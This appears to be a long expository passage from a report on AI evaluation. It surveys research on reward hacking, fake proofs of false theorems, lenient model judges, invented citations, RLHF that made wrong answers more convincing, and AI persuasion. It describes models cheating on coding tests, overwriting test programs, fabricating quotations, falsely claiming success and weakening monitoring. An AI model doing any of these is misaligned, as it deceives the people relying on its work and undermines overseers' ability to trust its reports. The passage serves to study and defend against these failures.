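Systems also need a way to admit that they do not know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare guessing with answering "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" unless p is zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering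 scores better on average only when the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points. *TruthRL* (2025) used a similar scheme in training, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an uncertain one and −1 for a wrong one, which puts the threshold at 50%.

These thresholds assume that the grader knows which answers are wrong. The client in the advice example approves 65% of fakes, so with a deduction of 1 point for each rejected answer, a fake earns 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 points on average, which is still more than "I don't know" earns. With a deduction of 2 points, a fake loses 0.05 points on average, and the system does best to say "I don't know" unless its honest answer has at least an 83% chance of being right.

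Penalties can also make a system too cautious. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns that training with penalties for errors can end with the system always abstaining. If a system answers "I don't know" on every attempt at a question, all the attempts get the same score, so training has no better attempt to reinforce.

### Repeated dealings

In the model, each answer is also a one-off, but evaluators often deal with the same system many times. If each fake has a 10% chance of exposure, a system that produces 20 of them has an 88% chance of being caught at least once. If the evaluator then stops trusting the system, it could lose much more than one approval.

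Honest work can also bring later benefits. In the model in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), an agent who improves keeps part of the benefit for later rounds, which reduces the effective cost of improving to 1 − βγ of its original value. One of these two factors measures how much the agent values the future, and the other measures how much of the improvement lasts. If both are 0.9, the effective cost is 0.19 of the original, so an evaluator may be able to make improving the better choice for the agent even when it costs about five times as much as gaming.

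Repetition had much less effect when language models played both sides. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to play experts who could see what a customer needed and customers who could not. The experts could cheat by selling a treatment that was too weak or unnecessary, or by overcharging. Fraud persisted over 16 rounds unless the researchers gave the experts an explicit concern for others. Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds had small and inconsistent effects. The customers paid attention to prices but not to the experts' incentives. In single-round markets, a rule that made experts solve the customer's problem brought customers back into the market, though experts could still overcharge.

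### Answers that are both right and persuasive

A real system can try to be both right and persuasive. Suppose the adviser makes an honest attempt and then presents it as persuasively as it can. The client might approve 75% of such answers when they are right and 65% when they are wrong, the same rate as for fakes. At p = 0.4, this earns 69% approval, more than a plain honest attempt (58%) or a fake (65%). But the lead over a fake is only four points, so a system would still do better to fake if skipping the work were worth more to it than those four points. Persuasive presentation also raises the share of approved answers that are wrong, from 52% for a plain honest attempt to 57%.

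An AI system can also make a partial effort. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts an economic model by Holmström and Milgrom in which an agent divides limited effort between several aspects of quality. The agent puts too little effort into the aspects the evaluator does not measure. For example, suppose accuracy and readability matter equally, but the evaluator scores only readability, so the agent gives accuracy half as much weight. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent will put 80% of its effort into readability and 20% into accuracy. It still attempts the task, but checks its answer much less than it should.

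### Fakes that training never finds

Even if faking would earn more reward, training can reinforce it only after the system has tried it. In the arithmetic experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), a checker approved any answer containing the word "python". One of the models never wrote the word during training, so it learned almost as if the checker were sound.

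Their other tests show why the break-even formula alone cannot predict the result of training. When the checker approved wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but avoided the complete collapse in accuracy seen when approval was certain. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error, even though they started with roughly a 20% chance of being right. By the formula, a fake that passed half the time should have earned more than an honest attempt. The models probably got better at arithmetic before they had produced enough of these fakes to learn to rely on them.

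When the word was "Certainly", by contrast, the models learned to put it at the start of answers that were still mostly sound. Accuracy rose but stopped well short of the level reached with a clean checker (64% against 86% for one model). Once nearly every answer earned full marks, training gave the models little incentive to improve.

Making a way to cheat harder to find may only delay its use. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems with exploitable hints. The model took longer to learn to exploit hints that required more steps to follow, but it eventually earned nearly full reward in every version. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, models could overwrite the program that tested their work. Only two of the eight models that had not seen examples of cheating learned to do it. In a separate study in their survey, however, models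 tried to cheat, failed, went back to honest work and later cheated successfully, most readily when honest work earned little reward.

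## Mathematical proofs and tested code

AI systems should gain least from faking their work on proofs and tested code, since a computer can check both. But evaluators check this work in three ways, and a pass means something different in each.

| Check | What a pass shows | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A proof checker reads a formal proof | The formal statement follows from its axioms and definitions | The formal statement may not be the one people meant |
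| A person or model reads a prose proof | The reader found no serious error | A step may be false or have no proof |
| A computer runs a program against tests | The program behaves as expected in the tested cases | The program may fail in cases that no test covers |

### Formal proofs

Lean is a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program at its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The kernel rejects a proof with even one gap, however confidently it is worded.

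In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, together with a version written for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, beating the standard approximations even slightly is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless P = NP. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Few people can judge an argument that unfamiliar, so a persuasive error would normally have a good chance of going unnoticed. Because Lean can check each step, nobody has to rely on how convincing the construction looks.

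The kernel's verdicts also make a good training signal, because a fake proof gets no reward. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof practised on about 80 million formal statements that software had translated from ordinary mathematical prose, with Lean checking the proofs. A bad translation does little harm here, because a proof of the wrong statement is still a valid proof. With a partner system for geometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a silver-medal score.

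An error in the formal statement matters a great deal when someone wants to know whether a particular theorem is true. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, but the formal version says "differ by at most two". Every prime differs from itself by zero, so the formal statement is true as long as there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. Lean, a proof checker, would correctly accept the proof, but the mathematician would have learned nothing about twin primes.

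A model that translates a problem into Lean itself may prove something weaker than the original, and it takes an expert to notice. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) gives this risk as one reason for using human graders instead of Lean to study university-level proofs. The risk is smaller for a famous conjecture, because many people know exactly what it should say and can compare the formal statement with it. Far fewer people can do this for a new theorem or a specification for a new piece of software.

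Formal proofs have also been harder to produce than prose proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a university mathematics competition. The best formal model tested solved less than 19% of the set, while Gemini 2.5 Pro proved almost 83% of a sample in prose. Seed-Prover, a system that used a more elaborate search, had reached 50% with formal proofs. AI has since produced formal proofs of far harder results, but an evaluator who accepts either format still lets a system choose prose, where a fake proof can pass.

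### Who can judge a prose proof

Dekoninck and colleagues also had 13 former IMO contestants and national finalists mark 5,062 prose proofs right or wrong. Six AI models wrote the proofs, which covered 1,010 competition problems. Two graders read about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those.

If the graders made mistakes independently, this level of agreement means that each was wrong about 5% of the time. That estimate may be too low, because most disagreements arose when one grader overlooked an error, and an error that both overlooked would have counted as agreement.

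GPT-5 matched the human verdicts on 89.3% of a test set of 292 proofs, or 90.8% when it graded each proof five times and took the majority verdict. Grading the whole set cost about $118, or 40 cents a proof. Only 36% of these proofs were correct, so an evaluator that rejected everything would have scored 64%. GPT-4.1 scored below that, at 61.4%. Four models judged both their own proofs and other models' proofs, and three of them were least accurate on their own, which is a problem for any system that checks its own work.

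Gonzalez and colleagues found much more lenient model judges in university-level mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading them, or roughly three quarters of an hour per proof. Seven models then graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strictest on this measure, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, while Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient, passed 74.8%. The experts had failed about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed.

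These results conflict less than they seem to. Of all the competition proofs, 64% were wrong, and GPT-5 misjudged 10.7%. Even if every mistake was accepting a wrong proof, it accepted at most 17% of the wrong ones. The newer model accepted wrong proofs in university mathematics at more than twice that rate, but the test was different. A proof had to score at least 0.9 out of 1 to pass, so some of the disagreements were about nearly complete proofs. The judges also had to give a score before explaining it. However, when they could write out their criticisms, they often described a serious flaw and then gave a generous score.

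Some of the extra credit was unrelated to the mathematics. The experts gave zero to files that contained only the problem and an error message because the solver had failed to return an answer. GPT-5.2 Pro gave several of these files 0.25 or 0.5, partly for including the correct problem statement. Two other judges, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical notation.

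### Steps that nobody proved

A prose proof can go wrong in a single sentence that sounds like background knowledge. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three questions from mathematicians' own research. All eight were wrong, and each relied on at least one important claim without a proof or citation. One proof called its central claim a "fundamental result in constructive field theory", but the claim was false. The rest of the argument followed correctly from it.

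Checking references would not have helped much. The audit confirmed 16 of the 22 citations and found no clear case of an invented one. An automatic search for phrases such as "standard argument", followed by a model's judgement, caught the unsupported claim in four of the eight proofs. It missed the other four because they used no such phrase. Some of those applied a real theorem where its conditions did not hold. This is a very small sample from a mid-range model, but it illustrates why a reader has to check what each step assumes as well as whether the next step follows.

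Models also seldom admit that they are stuck. They did so in only 114 of the more than 1,700 wrong solutions that Dekoninck and colleagues examined, and 109 of those came from OpenAI's o3. Checking only the final answer also misses invalid proofs. When graders required a valid proof as well as the right answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

### Proofs of false statements

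False theorems offer a cleaner test, because any "proof" of one must be wrong. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) built *BrokenMath* by having a model alter problems from 2025 competitions so that they were plausible but false. One original problem was to find all functions that satisfy a certain equation. The altered version was to prove that a nonzero function satisfies it, although none does. A former IMO medallist checked and refined the altered problems, leaving 504.

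GPT-5 tried to prove the false statement in 29.0% of cases, the lowest rate of the ten models tested. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest, at 70.2%. A model classified the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 95% of a sample of 250.

Models usually produced more false proofs on harder problems. On the problems that asked for a proof rather than a numerical or algebraic answer, GPT-5 accepted the false statement 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% of the time when it could not. All but two of the models showed a substantial gap of this kind. This fits the prediction that models gain more from faking when an honest attempt is likely to fail. It does not establish that the models were faking, because a model that can't solve the original problem is also less likely to notice that the new one is false.

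Telling the models to check the statement first reduced false proofs, with DeepSeek-V3.1's rate falling by 34 percentage points. Choosing between several answers helped less. When Qwen3-235B wrote four and picked the best, its rate fell by 8.6 points, even though the four often included an honest answer. Petrov and colleagues concluded that model judges often chose the false proof over an honest answer.

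QEDBench reports the same preference on an algebra problem that was false as stated. Some solvers "proved" it by inventing algebraic facts. The experts scored these answers at or near zero, while nearly every model judge gave them 0.9. In a problem about networks, half of the claim was false, and a solver correctly gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 reduced that answer's score to 0.75 because the solver had not proved what the problem asked for. A system trained on scores like these would get a higher reward for inventing a proof than for pointing out the mistake.

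Even an ordinarily lenient judge gives a weak system a reason to fake proofs. The pass rates reported for GPT-5.2 Pro imply that it approved about 91% of the proofs experts passed and 38% of those they failed. If a system has a 20% chance of proving a theorem, about 49% of its honest attempts would pass this judge. The system would then gain by submitting fakes instead if they took the same effort and slightly more than half of them passed.

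### Giving the judge a marking scheme

Models grade proofs more accurately when they are told what a good proof should contain. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts score 435 AI-written proofs from 0 to 7, then tested different setups for having a model score them. Without a reference solution or a marking scheme, o3 scored the weakest proofs 1.7 points too high on average. Their best evaluator, ProofGrader, gave o3 both documents and combined five separate gradings. When the final score was the median of the five, 77.7% of its scores were within a point of the experts'.

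ProofGrader still gave too much credit in 10.8% of cases and too little in 12.2%. These are probably percentages of all the proofs, since their sum is close to the 22.3% of scores that differed from the experts' by more than a point. ProofGrader treated some fatal errors as minor gaps. It also gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. An author who wanted to impress the evaluator would be likely to do both.

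In one test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and different evaluators each picked the proof they rated best. ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14 out of 7, close to the 4.62 that perfect picks would have averaged. Picks by an evaluator that could only mark proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48. But nobody had trained o3 to satisfy ProofGrader, and choosing among 16 attempts tests an evaluator far less severely than a long training run would.

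The marking schemes also relied on existing solutions, which nobody has for an open research problem. Koren tried a different approach on a problem in economic theory, having one model propose results and a second try to refute them. The exchange exposed three false claims. A model working alone, with no outside check, produced the most finished-looking paper. Koren describes the mathematics as unverified and the comparison as a single example, so it shows only that an unchecked paper can look the most finished.

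### What passing the tests leaves out

Computers run the tests that check code, but people choose those tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, the evaluation group METR (2026) compared test results with maintainers' reviews on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source software. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

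Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

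Some of the rejected patches had passed the tests but did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The models, which ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The gap does show that maintainers may care about much that tests do not measure.

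Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so it may reject a different but valid solution. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found only one case in which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

### Cheating on tests

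A weak test may miss an honest mistake, but a system can also look for a way to pass without doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures this with coding tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, so any model that passes has cheated. Frontier models often cheated, and stronger ones generally cheated more.

Models also cheat when a task has both an honest solution and a shortcut. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) covers this more common situation. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that 72% of the cheating episodes in that benchmark included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Thaman took this as a sign that models often present an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Models that behaved well on the standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder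 versions.

Cheating rates vary widely between models and tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* reports that the later Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to cheat, but the tasks were different, so the two figures do not measure how much Anthropic's models improved.

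Stronger models do not always cheat more. Rogero lists three studies with conflicting results. The coding company Cursor found more cheating in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench also found more cheating in more capable models, except among Claude models. SpecBench found less cheating in more capable models.

Asking a model not to cheat may not help. In a 2025 test by METR that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of attempts, and adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate unchanged. When the instructions told the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, the cheating rate rose to 95%.

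A shortcut can still produce working code. Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a related set of tasks, and judged that 63% of the successes came from finding a known solution instead of working one out. A copied solution may work well for the user, even though the score overstates the model's ability. Code that passes the tests without solving the problem is worse, because the score is misleading and the program is also wrong.

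*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) studies two ways of detecting cheating: having a language model inspect the work, and running hidden tests that the code's author has not seen. Hidden tests can catch a program written only to pass the visible ones, but a program with an honest mistake may fail them too. They are therefore better at finding wrong code than at showing whether the author cheated, though finding wrong code is often enough for a user who only needs working software.

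These problems also appear in everyday use. Transluce, a research organisation, searched real coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both, and that nearly 2% of sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases.

### How much checking remains

If AI-written code contained many more serious faults that tests and reviewers missed, programmers should eventually have to undo more of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, but the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence against a large increase in obvious failures, but weaker evidence about subtle ones, because a team reverses a change only after somebody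 notices a fault and decides not to repair it.

AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30% in research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not keep pace with coding activity either. Slow checking could be part of the reason, but so could the time it takes to design a product or a lack of demand for new ones.

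Formal proofs are therefore the easiest to check, provided people have already agreed on the statement being proved. Tests are nearly as easy to run, but they check only the cases they cover, and METR's maintainers still had to read the code to decide whether they wanted it. Prose proofs fit poorly in the same class because they are harder to check, even though they have a clear standard of correctness. An expert needed about 45 minutes to judge one in QEDBench, and the model judges that could do it with much less effort accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

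## Factual answers and long arguments judged by readers

No program can check most ordinary prose, so a person or a model has to read it and decide whether to believe it. A date takes a minute to look up, but a long argument takes much more work because the reader has to check several things about every source it cites. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, treat as separate questions whether a source exists, whether the citation gives its details correctly, and whether the source is relevant. A reader also needs to know whether the source supports the claim.

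Suppose a report makes 20 claims and cites a source for each. A reader might need one minute to confirm that a source exists and another ten to see whether it supports the claim, so checking everything would take more than three and a half hours. If two of the claims lack support and the reader checks four at random, the reader has about a 37% chance of finding at least one of them.

### Invented citations

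Checking that a source exists is the easiest part of judging a factual answer or a long argument. Mobini and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to suggest 20 publications relevant to each of 1,000 papers, without letting it search for them. A program matched 78.3% of the references to real publications when the model used low reasoning effort, and 84.8% at high effort. Not all of the rest were invented, since about 8% were possible matches even at high effort, and databases do not list everything.

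Some of these inventions reach the scientific literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They counted only the increase in unmatched references since language models came into wide use, because misprints and obscure sources have always left some references without a match. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. That August, the rate of invented references ranged from 0.21% on bioRxiv, an archive of biology papers, to 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

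Most of the affected papers had a few invented references among many real ones, which makes spot checks unreliable. If one reference in a list of 40 is invented, a reader who checks five has a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

Many people do not check references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verified citations from AI systems, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking them. Among reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports that a scan by the AI-detection company GPTZero found invented citations in 50 submissions to a machine-learning conference, and that the reviewers had flagged none of them. Zhao and colleagues tracked biology preprints that were later published in journals and found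 that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

Software could do much of this part of the work. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models against three databases, then trained a simple classifier to recognise the invented ones from their wording alone. Given one real and one invented citation from a model not included in its training data, the classifier would rate the invented one as more likely to be fake about 83% of the time.

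But a real source may not support the claim, just as some of the proofs that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee audited misapplied real theorems. Someone has to read and understand the material to catch such errors.

### Three minutes to judge an answer

Wen and colleagues measured what happens when training rewards a model for convincing readers who have little time. They used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average around 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words. The model chose between two answers and argued in writing for its choice. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had already determined the right answer.

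The model, a small version of Meta's Llama 2, first learned to imitate example answers and then went through RLHF. In one version of the experiment, the reward model was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments for this kind of question. In the other, it was a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two AI systems.

A third version used programming problems from a set called APPS. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. During training, the model earned its reward if its program passed just the two easiest. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had typically checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

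Human judges then compared the models' work before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. For the reading questions, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. At 250 words a minute, a judge could read about a fifth of a typical passage in that time. For the programs, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes each and could run the code. Judges in both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

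RLHF raised judges' approval by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward model, by 9.4 points with the general one, and by 14.3 points for programs, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one, and by 18.3 points for programs. After training with the task-specific reward model, the judges' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

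The judges seemed to try at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the judges in every version, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. The models answered correctly more often, and the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers rose much less than under the original rewards. On the reading questions, the judges often said they were unsure, because this training had not rewarded the model for explaining its answers convincingly.

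### How the wrong answers passed

The judges' comments help explain why they accepted more errors. Both the original and the trained model made up evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model produced fake quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also picked real phrases from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even a judge who looked them up.

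The trained model's arguments were more consistent too. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, while the trained model usually defended the same answer throughout. Its mistakes about cause and effect were also subtler.

The trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a judge had written, while the original model's typically failed the first. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer small, separate functions, so judges relied more on their tests. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

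In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear layout made its error easy to find.

### A re-examination of the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that they had meant to build on this experiment but found problems in its code. The code cut each story to at most 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to settle the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's response, so without the story they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

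Under these conditions, the model had little to gain from trying to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model learned to choose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave the full stories to the model and the general reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%, the level expected from guessing.

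In a further test, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the step-by-step reasoning but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to 50%, so most of the improvement had depended on access to the stories. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the older model or its prompts had contributed to the original decline. The result is still approval gaming, because the model earned more reward while still guessing.

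Chandna and colleagues re-examined only part of the original work. They had little computing power, and each run needed eight high-end processors for about three days. They did not repeat the human study or the programming experiment. They also did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward model, though that reward model had also lacked the stories. They did find that the programming experiment's software had cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

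### How much of the result survives

The original researchers replied that they had limited the information intentionally. They argued that people with little time cannot check every long source, so a reward model that isn't given the passage simulates realistic supervision. They added that training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this.

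This reply is only partly convincing. Many readers do judge an argument without opening its sources, as the spread of invented citations shows, and a reward model trained on their verdicts would have a similar weakness. But the judges in the experiment had the passage, and before RLHF they judged 57–59% of answers correctly. Their judgements contained some information about the story that the reward models never received. Evaluators' lack of time also doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer the question.

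The size of the effect is therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. In a well-designed system, the model would usually have the document it was asked about, and an honest attempt would be much more likely to succeed. InstructGPT, whose contractors could see the source text, made things up less often after RLHF.

The human results are harder to dismiss. Judges who had the passage accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, so training made its wrong answers more convincing even to people who had more information than the reward model. The programming result depends less on the missing text, because the judges could run the programs and most of the problem descriptions were complete. But the experiment used only ten judges, a small model and a reward based on two easy tests.

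Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on approval can give a model an incentive to mislead. The two pieces of work together fit the break-even model, because the language model had little chance of being right and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Restoring the stories fixed both problems at once, so the results do not show which problem matters more.

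### Explanations and false trust

Answers often come with an explanation, which may help readers spot mistakes or may simply make the answer more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with high-school graduates and problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict.

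Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups saw the answer with an argument for it, arguments for and against it, the reasoning trace the model wrote before answering, or a summary of that trace.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
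|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their figures, this share was highest when people saw no explanation, which contradicts their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increase false trust. One-sided explanations led people to accept slightly more wrong answers, but raised the acceptance of right answers much more.

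Arguments for and against gave the best results on both measures of error. Compared with the answer alone, they reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about seven percentage points while increasing acceptance of right ones. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance. The gap between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was also almost the same with a reasoning trace, which made people more willing to accept answers in general.

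People judged answers less accurately when they found the reasoning trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers, and their verdicts were right 55.8% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers, and their verdicts were right 66.7% of the time.

### Language models and paid persuaders

An explanation is more persuasive if its author can respond to doubts. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the experimenters told the persuader whether to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers could earn money for being right, and human persuaders could earn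 money if quiz takers chose the assigned answer.

Quiz takers chose a wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a human did. Claude's lead was smaller when arguing for the right answer (88.6% against 85.1%). In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was also better than the earlier human persuaders at promoting wrong answers, but not significantly better at promoting right ones.

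Word choice may explain part of Claude's advantage. Claude used more expressions of complete certainty, such as "totally" and "completely", and persuaders who used more of these words tended to be more successful. However, this correlation does not show that the words caused the difference, and DeepSeek used even more of them but was less persuasive overall.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly one point per question, mainly because people became less willing to accept Claude's wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they agreed with its later arguments less often (60.5% instead of 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. A system that misleads people when they can recognise the error may therefore lose some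 of its influence on later questions.

### Whether truth has an advantage

Claude succeeded 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. Comparing these rates directly would be misleading because the quiz takers already knew many of the answers. Compared with the 70.2% accuracy of people who worked alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one.

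But Claude had many more right answers to overturn than errors to correct. Its honest arguments removed about 41% of the errors people made alone, while its false arguments removed only about 22% of their right answers. The equivalent figures for human persuaders were 26% and 11%. By this measure, honest arguments were clearly more effective than false ones for both Claude and humans.

True claims had a much weaker persuasive advantage over false ones in a later set of experiments with harder questions. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used science, logic and probability questions that students had answered correctly only 47% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They found limited evidence of an advantage, and it appeared only when people were already very confident in their own answers. It did not appear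 when the adviser simply stated an answer without discussing it. People learned to trust accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones only when they found out after each question whether they had been right.

The two results are compatible if the advantage comes mainly from what the evaluator already knows. Someone who knows a country's capital has a reason to doubt a persuasive argument for a different city, but someone with no relevant knowledge may find the true and false arguments equally plausible. The people who depend most on the answer are therefore the least able to tell whether it is true.

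### Acceptance rates across the studies

The table brings together the acceptance rates for wrong answers in the studies of human readers.

| Study | Conditions | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---:|
| Wen and colleagues, reading, task-specific reward | Passage available, three minutes | 41.0% before RLHF, 65.1% after |
| Wen and colleagues, reading, general reward | Passage available, three minutes | 46.7% before RLHF, 70.2% after |
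| Wen and colleagues, programs | Ten minutes, able to run the code | 18.3 points higher after RLHF |
| Palod and colleagues | Science problems that most participants could not solve | 46.9% to 58.0%, depending on the explanation |
| Liu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Live chat about quiz questions | 45.7% |
| Liu and colleagues, human persuaders | Live chat about the same questions | 35.4% |
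| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 | Live chat about a different mix of questions | 34.7% |

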